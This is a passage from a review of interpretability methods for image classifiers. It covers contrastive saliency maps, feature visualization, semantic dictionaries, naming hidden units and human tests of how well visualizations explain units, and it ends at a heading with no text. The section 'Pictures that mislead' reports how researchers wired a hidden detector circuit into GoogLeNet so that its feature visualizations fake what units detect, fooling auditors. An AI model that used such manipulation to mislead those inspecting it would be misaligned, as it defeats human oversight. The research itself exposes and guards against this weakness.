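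Other researchers have also found that Grad-CAM responds to the class when many methods don't. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) applied seven methods to one image and varied the target class. Except for Grad-CAM's, most of the maps barely changed. *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization* (Gur, Ali and Wolf, 2021) attributes the problem to a "saliency bias", in which strongly active features dominate the map whatever class the user chose.

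Gur and colleagues list layer-wise relevance propagation among the methods they describe as insensitive to the chosen class. It passes the class score back through the network and divides it at each layer among the units that contributed. A contrastive version does this once for the chosen class and once for all the others together, scales the second result to the same total, and subtracts it from the first. The final map's values sum to zero, and evidence that makes up the same share of both results cancels out.

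Grad-CAM's sensitivity to the chosen class depends on using a late layer. Rebuffi and colleagues found that features are less class-specific in layers closer to the input. If a channel in an early layer is active on both a dog and a cat, Grad-CAM's averaging removes differences between derivatives that might have distinguished the dog from the cat. Rebuffi and colleagues tested this on photographs with labelled objects by checking whether a map's brightest point fell on the right object. With a ResNet50, Grad-CAM scored 90.3% at its best layer, but at most layers it did worse than always pointing to the centre of the image, which scored 69.6%.

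### The two likeliest classes

Comparing the network's first choice with its second is more useful in practice than comparing a corgi with a spider. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, drew maps for the first and second choices on ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly, from a random sample of 1,000 for each network. They marked the brightest 5% of pixels in each map and calculated the share that the two maps had in common.

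Williamson and colleagues tested their own method, CASE, against Grad-CAM and four related methods, which differ mainly in how they weight the channels. Their null hypothesis was that the median overlap is at least 50%. In the table, "yes" means the test rejected this hypothesis, which is evidence that the two maps typically share less than half of their brightest pixels. DenseNet appears twice because they tried two of its layers.

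| Method | ConvNeXt | ResNet | VGG | DenseNet, last convolution | DenseNet, final normalisation layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Grad-CAM++ | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| LayerCAM | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| ScoreCAM | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AblationCAM | no | no | no | yes | no |
| CASE | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Grad-CAM, the best known of these methods, passed only on DenseNet, and it failed there too when Williamson and colleagues switched from the last convolution to the normalisation layer just before the classifier. They attribute the pass to sparse activity in the last convolution, where fewer than 20 channels were active on average for each class, against roughly 1,050 in the normalisation layer. They argue that these few channels are highly specific to the class. They also retrained DenseNet five times on a smaller set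 of images, and all the methods still passed.

The last convolution probably has few active channels simply because it has few channels. In the standard version of this DenseNet, it outputs only 32, which the network joins to 1,888 channels from earlier layers before it classifies the image. A map of this layer therefore covers only a small part of the evidence. The normalisation layer contains all 1,920 channels, which makes it a fairer counterpart to the layers used in the other networks. For each method, the results at that layer are the same as for ResNet.

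A "no" in the table does not prove that two maps are identical. Overlaps of 55% and 100% are both compatible with the null hypothesis, and a test can also fail to reject a false hypothesis because the data are too scattered. The typical overlap was probably above half in most cases, since the p-values were mostly 1 in a one-sided test on hundreds of images. This is less clear for Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt, where the p-value was 0.87. The paper's abstract calls the maps nearly identical, which is a stronger claim than the test supports.

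A "yes" is also weak evidence that the maps differ in a useful way. Two random selections of 5% of the pixels would share 5% of their pixels on average, so two maps could pass the test with an overlap of 45%, nine times the amount expected by chance.

The test also covers only 5% of the image, which is about two and a half cells on a 7 × 7 grid, so the overlap mostly indicates whether the two maps peak in the same place. The maps for Labrador and beagle in the invented layer do, so the method would fail the test despite calculating both maps correctly. This may be why Grad-CAM does well in the comparisons with unlikely classes and badly here. A network's two most likely classes are often similar, such as two breeds of dog, and the network may well use the same part of the image as evidence for both.

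### Removing what the rivals share

CASE tries to remove the shared evidence before drawing the map. For a class $u$, the program first looks up which three classes the network most often confuses with it on a separate set of images. It calculates the gradient $\gamma_u$ of the class score with respect to the activations of the last convolutional layer, and the average gradient $\bar\gamma$ of the three rivals. Then it removes the part of $\gamma_u$ that points in the same direction as $\bar\gamma$:

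$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \frac{\langle \gamma_u, \bar\gamma \rangle}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

The rest works much as in Grad-CAM, using what remains of the gradient.

In the invented layer, the gradient at every position is (1, 3, 0) for Labrador and (2, 0, 0) for beagle, in the order floppy ear, golden fur and stripes. With beagle as the only rival, CASE subtracts half of the beagle gradient from the Labrador gradient and leaves (0, 3, 0). Only the fur still counts, which describes well what sets a Labrador apart from a beagle here. For beagle with Labrador as the rival, CASE leaves (1.8, −0.6, 0). The channel weights now differ as they should, but multiplying them by the activations and adding up the channels gives the map 3, 1.5, 0, 0 for both classes, which hides the difference again.

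CASE does better on real networks, where it was the only method to pass on every network. The distinctive features of different classes presumably often lie in different places, such as the head of one bird and the wing of another. Using one, five or ten rival classes instead of three made little difference.

Maps could also differ between classes because they highlight irrelevant pixels. To check this, Williamson and colleagues removed the brightest 5% of pixels and measured how much the network's confidence in its answer fell.

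| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | 0.205 | 0.116 | 0.141 | 0.132 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.192 | 0.113 | 0.136 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.187 | 0.124 | 0.140 | 0.102 |
| LayerCAM | 0.169 | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.154 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.206 | 0.125 | 0.135 | 0.147 |
| AblationCAM | 0.170 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.135 |

On ConvNeXt, CASE found pixels that were significantly more influential than those found by LayerCAM and AblationCAM. No method differed significantly from CASE on DenseNet or ResNet. On VGG, LayerCAM and ScoreCAM did significantly better than CASE. The paper's text also includes Grad-CAM++ among the methods that beat CASE on VGG, but the figures show a smaller drop for Grad-CAM++ than for CASE. Williamson and colleagues suggest that evidence shared by several classes can matter more for the network's confidence than evidence specific to one. Contrastive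 maps leave out shared evidence on purpose, so this measure is not an ideal test of them.

Projection can also go wrong when a class and its rivals have nearly parallel gradients, because almost none of the class's gradient remains to be shown. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 maps, and in every one the remainder was at least a ten-thousandth of the original gradient. That rules out blank maps, but a remainder of one thousandth would have passed the check, and scaling the colours would make it look like any other map.

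CASE also uses the same rival classes for every image of a class. If a photograph shows a dog and a cat and the network gives them similar scores, the map for "Labrador" may still contrast it only with other dogs. Williamson and colleagues did not compare CASE experimentally with other contrastive methods, some of which choose the rival classes separately for each image.

### Explaining the probability instead of the score

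Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, argue that a map of a single class score is unsuitable for explaining a classification, even when it is calculated perfectly. In the invented layer, raising the weight of golden fur by 5 for all three classes adds 7.5 to every score, so the probabilities stay the same. But the value at P1 rises from 5 to 10 on the Labrador map and from 0 to 5 on the tiger cat map, which now has a bright patch on the dog nearly as strong as the one on the cat.

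Their solution is to start backpropagation from the probability $P_t$ of the target class $t$ instead of its score $S_t$. The derivatives of the softmax function are:

$$\frac{\partial P_t}{\partial S_t} = P_t(1-P_t), \qquad \frac{\partial P_t}{\partial S_s} = -P_t P_s \quad \text{for } s \neq t$$

The chain rule combines them with the gradients of the scores:

$$\nabla P_t = P_t(1-P_t)\left[\nabla S_t - \sum_{s \neq t} \frac{P_s}{1-P_t}\,\nabla S_s\right]$$

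The expression in brackets, which Wang and Wang call the weighted contrast, is the target's gradient minus a weighted average of its rivals' gradients. Each rival's weight is its share of the rivals' total probability, so the most probable rivals count most. Since the weights add up to one, evidence that helps all classes equally cancels out. The factor in front of the brackets is the same for the whole image and affects only the map's overall brightness.

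The same formula applies to class activation maps and to Grad-CAM, as long as the program leaves out the final ReLU, because negative values now mark evidence for the rivals. With scores of 7.5, 6 and 6, Labrador has a probability of 69% and the other two have about 15% each. For Labrador, the two rivals therefore get weights of 0.5. For beagle, Labrador gets 0.82 and tiger cat 0.18. The contrastive maps, without the common factor, look like this:

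| Position | Labrador | Beagle | Tiger cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 3.00 | −0.09 | −4.82 |
| P2 | 1.50 | −0.04 | −2.41 |
| P3 | −3.00 | −1.09 | 6.00 |
| P4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The Labrador and beagle maps now look different. The dog counts clearly in favour of Labrador but has almost no effect on the probability of beagle, because what it adds to the Labrador score offsets what it adds to the beagle score. The cat counts against both breeds, even though it leaves their scores unchanged. A negative value on the cat therefore doesn't mean that stripes lower the Labrador score, and a viewer has to know this to read the map correctly. The map still doesn't show that the ears favour beagle.

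Simpler ways to account for competing classes lose more information. One method subtracts the plain average over all other classes. In a classifier for 200 kinds of bird, most of these are irrelevant to the photograph, so the average is small and the map hardly changes. Another method subtracts only the highest-scoring other class. The maps for the top two classes are then exact negatives of each other, and a third candidate has no influence on either.

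Wang and Wang tested the weighted contrast on photographs of birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars. They fine-tuned a VGG network on each collection and used only images for which the second most likely class had a probability above 10%. For each map, they kept the regions with positive values and blurred the rest, then did the reverse. In one bird photograph, the network gave "black-footed albatross" a probability of 22% and "northern fulmar" 73%. Keeping the regions that Grad-CAM marked as evidence for the albatross lowered its probability to below 5%, while keeping those marked by the contrastive map raised it to 84%.

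The averages for the bird collection show the same problem. The next table gives the second most likely bird's probability as a share of the top two birds' combined probability. It includes results from the original paper and from a later attempt to reproduce it, *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025).

| Map for the second-likeliest bird | Whole image | Only positive regions | Only negative regions |
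|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, original | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Weighted contrast, original | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Grad-CAM, reproduction | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Weighted contrast, reproduction | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.20 |

In the original experiment, the regions that Grad-CAM marked as evidence for the second bird supported that class no more than the regions it marked as evidence against it. The sign of the Grad-CAM map was therefore useless for choosing between the two birds. The contrastive map separated the regions well in both studies.

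### What the reproduction found

Eriksson and colleagues had to write most of the code themselves and found several errors in the paper. In another experiment, Wang and Wang had changed each pixel very slightly in the direction given by different kinds of gradient. The printed equation was wrong, and Wang and Wang confirmed that they had limited the changes to 0.003, not the stated 0.001. With these corrections, the main result held. Following the gradient of the score raised the score, while following the weighted contrast raised the probability and the network's accuracy.

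They could not reproduce the look of the heatmaps. Their own had much larger negative areas, and they could not find out why because the paper didn't explain how its maps were drawn. This matters because people judge these maps by eye, and a different colour scale can apparently make a mostly positive map look mostly negative.

Eriksson and colleagues also call the numerical results "very expected". The method calculates which changes would affect the probability, and the experiments then measure the probability, so it would have been surprising if a map of the score had done better. They add that starting from the probability was not new. They see the paper's main contribution as showing that this produces a contrast with all the other classes. The experiments do show that the choice between score and probability has a large effect, which matters because many software tools leave that choice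 unexplained.

Grad-CAM and the weighted contrast differ little when the network is confident. On bird photographs where the second most likely class had a probability below 10%, the leading bird had an average share of 98.5%. Keeping only the positive regions left it at 98.1% with Grad-CAM and 97.9% with the weighted contrast. The difference was somewhat larger for the negative regions, at 44% and 35%. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that subtracting the other classes changes little because their many weak contributions partly cancel out and the leading class's contributions are three to four times as large.

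The formula gives little weight to a class with a tiny probability. This may not matter when the network is confident and correct. But when it is confident and wrong, the user wants to compare its answer with the true class, which may have a tiny probability.

On vision transformers, Grad-CAM mostly produced maps that seemed unrelated to the image, probably because these networks mix information from distant patches. A method that traces attention back through the layers worked better. For a photograph with similar scores for pad thai and a rice dish, the method highlighted the noodles for pad thai and the rice for the rice dish, and the contrastive version gave more detail.

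### Letting the user choose the comparison

When the classifier makes a confident mistake, the user needs to name the class to compare with. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) treat this as a general problem in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, arguing that people often misread saliency maps because nobody has stated which question the map answers. They sort the possible questions along two axes, reference frame and granularity. The reference frame is either a single class ("Why husky?") or a contrast ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"). Granularity ranges from a single class to a group such as dogs or cars. The axes can be mixed, as in "Why sports car and not other cars?"

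Most gradient methods can handle all of these questions with a small change, because backpropagation can start from any combination of scores. The invented layer gives the following maps.

| Question | Starting point | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why Labrador? | Labrador | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Why Labrador and not beagle? | Labrador − beagle | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Why a dog? | Labrador + beagle | 9 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
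| Why a dog and not a cat? | Labrador + beagle − tiger cat | 9 | 4.5 | −6 | 0 |

The first three maps would again look the same once the program scales the colours, so a map needs a caption with the question it answers, even when the calculation is right.

Elisha and colleagues answer "Why this class and not the rest of its group?" by subtracting the sum of all the other classes in the group. Their group "car" contains ten classes. If wheels add one point to each class's raw score, the contrast for "sports car" is 1 − 9 = −8, so the wheels appear as strong evidence against a sports car even though they don't distinguish it from the others. Subtracting the average of the other nine classes would give zero. Wang and Wang's weights avoid the problem because they add up to one.

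To evaluate contrastive maps, Elisha and colleagues propose a measure called the Contrastive Contrastivity Score. It takes a map of what favours class B over class A, blacks out the strongest 10% of the image, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. At each step $\alpha$ it compares the two probabilities for the altered image $x_\alpha$, and the score is the area under the resulting curve:

$$\mathrm{CCS} = \mathrm{AUC}_{\alpha}\left[P_A(x_\alpha) - P_B(x_\alpha)\right]$$

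In the experiments, A is the network's top class and B is the next best class from the same group. A good map highlights the evidence for B, so removing that evidence should leave the network predicting A rather than B. Three further measures cover the questions about groups.

The comparison covered ten combinations of method and network type on three collections of photographs. For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, Iterated Integrated Attributions, which combines gradients from several layers, scored 25.1 on the contrastive measure, followed by Grad-CAM at 22.6 and ScoreCAM at 22.1. Two methods that work directly on pixels did much worse, scoring 15.9 and 13.5. Among the methods tested on transformers, a version of Grad-CAM adapted for them came last. The order was much the same on all three collections.

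Several of the same researchers developed the winning method, which ranked only third out of five on an older contrastive measure for the same ResNet50. Elisha and colleagues take this as a sign that the older measure is flawed, because the method's maps look focused and contrastive. This reasoning is circular, because the measures are supposed to test whether the maps are contrastive.

They also conclude that explaining groups is easier than explaining classes, because the group measures gave higher scores. This doesn't follow, since the measures use different formulas. For example, the contrastive score doesn't subtract the gap between A and B in the untouched photograph, so it can be high just because the network already scored A far above B. The scores can be used to rank methods on one question, but not to tell which question is easier. The study also didn't test whether people understood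 the maps better once they knew the question.

### All the classes at once

Users who have to choose which classes to compare may miss a rival class they hadn't thought of. Olah and colleagues designed a display that starts from all 1,000 classes. For each position in a hidden layer, their program estimates the position's contribution to each class score by multiplying each channel's activation by the rate at which it raises the score, then adding up the products. Each position then has 1,000 numbers instead of one.

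In the invented layer, P1's list for Labrador, beagle and tiger cat is (5, 4, 0), P2's is (2.5, 2, 0) and P3's is (0, 0, 6). An ordinary saliency map shows one number from each list. The full lists are enough for every comparison in this section, because each comparison is a sum or difference of their entries.

For a layer with 14 × 14 positions and 1,000 classes, there are 196,000 numbers, too many for anyone to read. Olah and colleagues therefore use dimensionality reduction, which replaces long lists of numbers with short ones while keeping similar lists similar as far as possible. The short lists determine the colours of what they call a multi-directional saliency map, so positions that support similar classes get similar colours. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, each animal might get its own colour without anyone having picked the classes first. The program lays these colours over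 a grid in which the size of each cell shows how strongly the layer responded there.

A colour on a screen consists of only three numbers, so the compression loses most of the detail. It is likely to lose small differences between similar classes first, and these are often what the user wants to see. Suppose the invented layer had a fifth position with the list (4, 5, 0), where the evidence favours beagle. A method that keeps only the two strongest patterns in the lists would keep roughly "dog" and "tiger cat". P1 and the new position would have almost the same colour, although one favours Labrador and the other beagle. The colours also have no meaning of their own, unlike the brightness of an ordinary heatmap. If the program calculates the compression separately for each photograph, the same colour can stand for dogs in one and furniture in another.

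Olah and colleagues make up for some of this with a legend. When the user moves the pointer over a position, the legend lists the classes to which that position contributes most. This restores the numbers that the colour left out, but only for the leading classes at one position at a time. The colours help users decide where to point, so users can easily overlook a difference that the compression has removed.

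At P1, the legend would show 5 for Labrador and 4 for beagle. This is more information than either heatmap gives, but, as Olah and colleagues acknowledge, the display still makes it hard to separate the things a layer detects at the same position. A user pointing at the dog's head would learn that Labrador scores one point higher there, but not that the fur outweighed the ears.

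## Showing what a hidden unit detects

The channels in the invented layer have names, so readers can see that golden fur outweighed floppy ears at P1. Channels in a real network have only index numbers. Users can understand a pixel as a colour at a place and a class score as the score for a category, but "channel 143 has an activation of 2.3" means nothing to them. An explanation in terms of hidden units therefore needs to show what each unit responds to. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* does this with feature visualization, which produces a synthetic picture for each unit.

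### From noise to a picture

The researcher first decides what the picture should maximise. *Feature Visualization* lists several options, including one channel at a single position, a channel across the whole image, and a class score. Most of the pictures in that article use a whole channel. If $a_k(x)$ is the average activation of channel $k$ for an image $x$, the program looks for the image

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[a_k(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

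where $R$ is a penalty for unnatural-looking images and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The program starts from random noise and improves the image in small steps of size $\eta$, a procedure known as gradient ascent:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x\big[a_k(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

This takes far more computation than a gradient saliency map, which needs only one pass. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran at least 2,500 steps, and one batch of pictures took between 2 and 90 minutes on a graphics card.

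For example, the two-pixel edge detector from earlier subtracts the left pixel from the right one, so its gradient is −1 for the left pixel and +1 for the right. Each step darkens the left pixel and brightens the right one until they are black and white. The result is a picture of an edge, which is what the detector responds to.

In a deep network, the same procedure without a penalty mostly produces noise. The image fills with fine patterns that activate the channel strongly but look like nothing in particular. *Feature Visualization* describes three families of remedies, which researchers often combine:

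- Frequency penalties discourage differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at every step.
- Random transformations shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive such changes can grow.
- Learned priors steer the search towards images that a generative model considers realistic.

Each remedy also affects what the picture shows. Suppose the penalty for the edge detector is $\lambda$ times the absolute difference between the two pixels. When the right pixel is brighter, the objective becomes $(1-\lambda)(x_{\text{right}} - x_{\text{left}})$. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the full edge appears, but if it is above 1, the best image is a uniform grey. A strong penalty can thus erase the feature it was meant to show. Learned priors give the most photorealistic results, but viewers can't tell which details came from the unit and which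 from the generative model.

Recent work still uses these remedies. *SALVE* (2025) penalises large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels, and also applies random transformations. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO, which represents the image as a sum of waves and changes how the waves line up but not how strong they are. This is meant to keep the result close to natural images.

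### From one position to a whole layer

With a picture for every channel, a program can build what Olah and colleagues call a semantic dictionary. The program takes the activations at one position, pairs each with the picture of its channel, and sorts the pairs from strongest to weakest activation. At P1, the user would see a floppy ear with the value 2, followed by golden fur with the value 1. The order reflects how strongly the network detected each feature, so the ear comes first even though fur contributed 3 points to the Labrador score and ears only 2.

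A layer such as Inception 4d has 528 channels at each of 196 positions, so nobody could read all the dictionaries. An activation grid instead shows one picture per position. The activations at a position form a list, or vector, and the program makes the picture by optimising an image to maximise the sum of the channels, weighted by those activations. The picture shows the combination of features that the network detected there.

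Such pictures show the relative sizes of the activations but not their overall strength. Olah and colleagues therefore scale the area of each cell by the length of its vector (the square root of the sum of the squared activations). The following grid shows the result for the invented layer.

| Position | Ear, fur, stripes | Picture in the cell | Relative area |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2, 1, 0 | floppy ear with golden fur | 2.24 |
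| P2 | 1, 0.5, 0 | the same | 1.12 |
| P3 | 0, 0, 3 | stripes | 3.00 |
| P4 | 0, 0, 0 | none | 0 |

P1 and P2 get the same picture because their activations have the same proportions, but P2's cell is half as large. The largest cell shows the cat's stripes, although the classifier chose Labrador. A grid summarizes what the layer detected, without reference to any class. Users can also compare grids from different layers to see how the detected features change.

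### Pictures, photographs or words

A simpler way to show what a unit detects is to find the photographs in a collection that activate it most. These photographs are easy to recognise, but they contain more than the feature. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its top photographs would probably show birds, so a viewer couldn't tell whether it responds to feathers, beaks, claws or blue sky. *Feature Visualization* argues that optimisation separates the causes of a unit's response from things that merely occur alongside them.

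Photographs show more variety than a single optimised picture. One picture optimised to activate a GoogLeNet unit contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the top of a dog's head. Further optimised pictures, some without eyes, suggested that it mostly responded to the texture of fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

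Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for a compromise. They criticise the usual selection of photographs above some activation threshold because many of those photographs lie just above it, so a slightly different threshold can change the apparent meaning of the unit. If $p(x)$ is the probability of an image among natural images and $s(x)$ the activation it causes, they propose to draw examples from

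$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary images, and increasing $\beta$ makes strongly activating images more common without a sharp cutoff. In an artificial two-dimensional test, at the highest level tested, the new distribution was about half as sensitive to a small change in the target as the thresholded distribution was. A diffusion model, which is a type of image generator, creates the real images. Because this model is also a learned prior, viewers still have to ask which details it added.

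*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) places photographs with high and low activation next to reconstructions in which the feature has been turned up or down. If only a bird's feathers change, the viewer no longer has to guess whether the unit responds to the feathers or the beak.

One can also name the unit, which Network Dissection (Bau and colleagues, 2017) does automatically. It uses images in which people have outlined a fixed set of concepts, and checks how well the areas where a unit is active match the outlines of each concept. If the match is close enough, the unit is named after the concept. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that the method can only find concepts in this set. A unit might have an obvious meaning for people and still go unnamed because nobody outlined the concept it detects.

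Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, had people name what a network's hidden features detect. For each of 12 bird species, they trained a small network that reduced a bird classifier's 4,096 hidden features to 5 with almost no loss of accuracy. For each photograph, they kept the smallest set of these features that supplied at least 90% of the evidence for the species, and drew a heatmap for each feature in the set. Five annotators sorted the heatmaps into groups and named the groups, without knowing which feature had produced which heatmap.

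For most species, the annotators left roughly 20% to 40% of the heatmaps unnamed, usually because these looked like noise. They mostly agreed on which ones to name. When Hamidi-Haines and colleagues paired one annotator's groups one to one with another's, on average 78% of the heatmaps that both had named fell into matching groups. The names of matched groups were equivalent for only 57% of the heatmaps, but for 98% they at least partly overlapped in meaning, as with "wing" and "open wing".

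Depending on the species, on average only 37% to 77% of a feature's named heatmaps belonged to its most common group. This is evidence against giving each feature a single name, though the annotators may also have split one meaning into several groups. Because the annotators saw only heatmaps, they mostly named body parts, such as "eye" or "wing". A heatmap centred on the eye would be named "eye" whether the feature detected the eye's shape, its colour or the feathers around it.

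Olah and colleagues prefer pictures to names because even correct names lose detail. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to respond to slightly different lengths, degrees of droopiness and surroundings. If all of them are labelled "floppy ear", the user can't see why the network has more than one. Some familiar sights, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water, have no short name, and a network may also learn features for which people have no concept.

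Names for hidden units can be counted, searched and compared, which is hard to do with pictures. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues used one annotator's names to report that the network's evidence for the black-capped vireo consisted of "eye" alone in 88% of the photographs. A bird expert could then judge whether the eye is enough to identify the species. Programs can also name far more units than people could. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes one approach, which passes a unit's top photographs to a language model. A name is also easier to prove wrong, because anyone can check "floppy ear" against new photographs, while two people can interpret the same odd picture differently without noticing. For the floppy-ear detectors, the best label is probably the name together with the picture.

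### Units with several meanings

All of these labels depend on a unit meaning roughly the same thing in every photograph. Olah and colleagues acknowledge this for semantic dictionaries. They found that many of GoogLeNet's units seem to correspond to meaningful ideas, but many do not. Some are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, one unit in layer 4e responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies.

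A hidden unit that responds to both cats and cars can mislead users of a semantic dictionary. If the dictionary represents the unit with a picture of a cat, users may think the network detected a cat in a street photograph when it detected a car, even though the unit's activation is correct.

One solution is to make several pictures at once and reward the program for making them different. *Feature Visualization* measures similarity with a table of how strongly each pair of channels is active together, ignoring where in the image this happens:

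$$G_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} A_i(x,y)\,A_j(x,y)$$

The program computes this table for every picture, compares the tables, and subtracts a penalty for each similar pair. For the unit in layer 4e, this method revealed the cars as well as the cats and foxes. It can also create differences unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes. Even a complete set of pictures shows only what the unit can respond to, so the user still has to work out which of those things it is responding to in a given photograph.

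### Testing the pictures on people

If a picture conveys what a unit detects, people who have seen it should be able to predict which photographs will activate the unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it very weakly, then decided which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The reference images were either optimised pictures or real photographs.

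The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with optimised pictures, where guessing would give 50%. With photographs, they were right 92% of the time and answered almost four seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was nearly the same for photographs (91%) but fell to 72% for optimised pictures. People with experience of neural networks did no better than others. Units hand-picked for their clear pictures gave only slightly better results than random ones, and the difference was not significant.

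The test may seem biased against optimised pictures, because photographs resemble other photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that users want to know how a network handles photographs. This is a good reply when the pictures are used to explain classifications of photographs, as they are in semantic dictionaries. But the test doesn't measure whether optimised pictures isolate causes, which is the main argument for them. The feather unit's top photographs would help people pick out another bird even if they never realised that the feathers mattered.

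In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether feature visualizations help people identify which parts of an image cause a unit to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet unit and made two copies. In one copy, a square covered the part that mattered most to the unit, and in the other, a square covered the part that mattered least. Each square had the average colour of the pixels it covered. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more strongly. Each of the five conditions had fifty participants, recruited online.

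| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine optimised pictures | about 67% |
| Photographs, photographs blurred except for one patch, or a mixture of photographs and optimised pictures | 66% to 67% |

Optimised pictures helped a little, but no more than photographs did, even though this test should have favoured them. A mixture of five photographs and four optimised pictures worked no better than nine of either kind, although many researchers recommend showing both together. The optimised pictures were diverse, so a lack of variety is unlikely to explain the result.

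### Nine networks and a harder test

Olah and colleagues thought GoogLeNet's units seemed unusually meaningful, so other networks might have done worse. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated Borowski and colleagues' test on nine networks, with 84 randomly chosen units from each and at least 63 participants per network and type of image. With photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet. People did better with photographs than with optimised pictures on every network where both were tested. The two vision transformers had no optimised pictures because the standard method didn't produce coherent ones for them.

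The most important result came from a harder version of the test, run on two networks. Earlier tests took the two new photographs from the extreme ends of the unit's range, but this one took them from around the 99th percentile of activation and its counterpart at the low end. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs, and fell almost to chance when they were optimised pictures. People seem to learn from the references what activates the unit most, but little about its more ordinary responses. This is a serious problem for semantic dictionaries, which attach the same picture to an activation whether it is extreme or only fairly strong.

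Colin and colleagues found a flaw in this kind of test. Participants can sometimes answer by ruling out the photograph that resembles the weakly activating references, without understanding what the unit detects. To measure this, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which should give participants almost no help. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32. In the earlier study, they had been right 83% of the time for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. The transformer's earlier result is therefore about 26 points above its new baseline, compared with about 23 points for ResNet-50.

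Comparisons between networks are therefore unreliable. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) adds to the doubt, because its automatic measures showed large differences between common networks, with vision transformers usually scoring low. The advantage of photographs over optimised pictures is better supported. Borowski and colleagues also ran a version with a single strongly activating reference and no weakly activating ones, which removes this shortcut. Photographs still scored higher, at 73% compared with about 64% for optimised pictures.

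### Pictures that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its units produce almost any picture. They added a small circuit to GoogLeNet that works as follows:

1. A detector checks whether the input is a natural photograph or an image from the optimisation process. It was right 99.49% of the time, since the optimisation starts from noise and never looks much like a photograph.
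2. If the input is a photograph, the circuit passes on the activation of the original unit, for example one for feathers.
3. If the input is an optimised image, the circuit passes on the activation of another unit, for example one for doughnuts.

The new unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its picture shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer, and could also make the units display the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second method, which needs no detector, they gave all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 nearly the same picture without changing the accuracy. The company that built a network could therefore deceive an outside auditor who relied on such pictures.

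Most networks contain no such circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary GoogLeNet. They made a picture for each class, fed it back into the network, and compared its activations in every layer with those for photographs of the same class. They scored similarity on a scale where 1 means the picture is as similar to these photographs as they are to each other, and 0 means it is no more similar to them than photographs of different classes are to each other. The scores stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

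An optimised picture of a cat thus activates the class "cat" largely without the intermediate activity that real cats cause. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. This conclusion is somewhat broader than the experiment supports, since it covered only class scores. Semantic dictionaries use pictures of channels in the middle of the network, which might do better or worse.

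Geirhos and colleagues also prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting a unit's activations from their maximum and minimum can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint of the unit's range. Even ideal optimised pictures show only what activates a unit most and least, which doesn't determine how it responds to other images. For example, two units could both respond most to the same floppy ear and least to the same blank wall, while one responds strongly to a beagle in profile and the other hardly at all.

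This concerns the worst case. The pictures can still be useful in practice, since the people who got 72% or 82% right with them had clearly learned something. But the worst-case result is consistent with the sharp drop in accuracy when the photographs were less extreme. Geirhos and colleagues recommend always using the pictures alongside photographs, and using them to explore a network and form hypotheses but not to confirm them. They add that photographs are not a complete safeguard, because other researchers have manipulated those too. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), a study of tissue images, gives similar advice and warns against treating the pictures as faithful reconstructions of how a network decides.

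### Choosing different units

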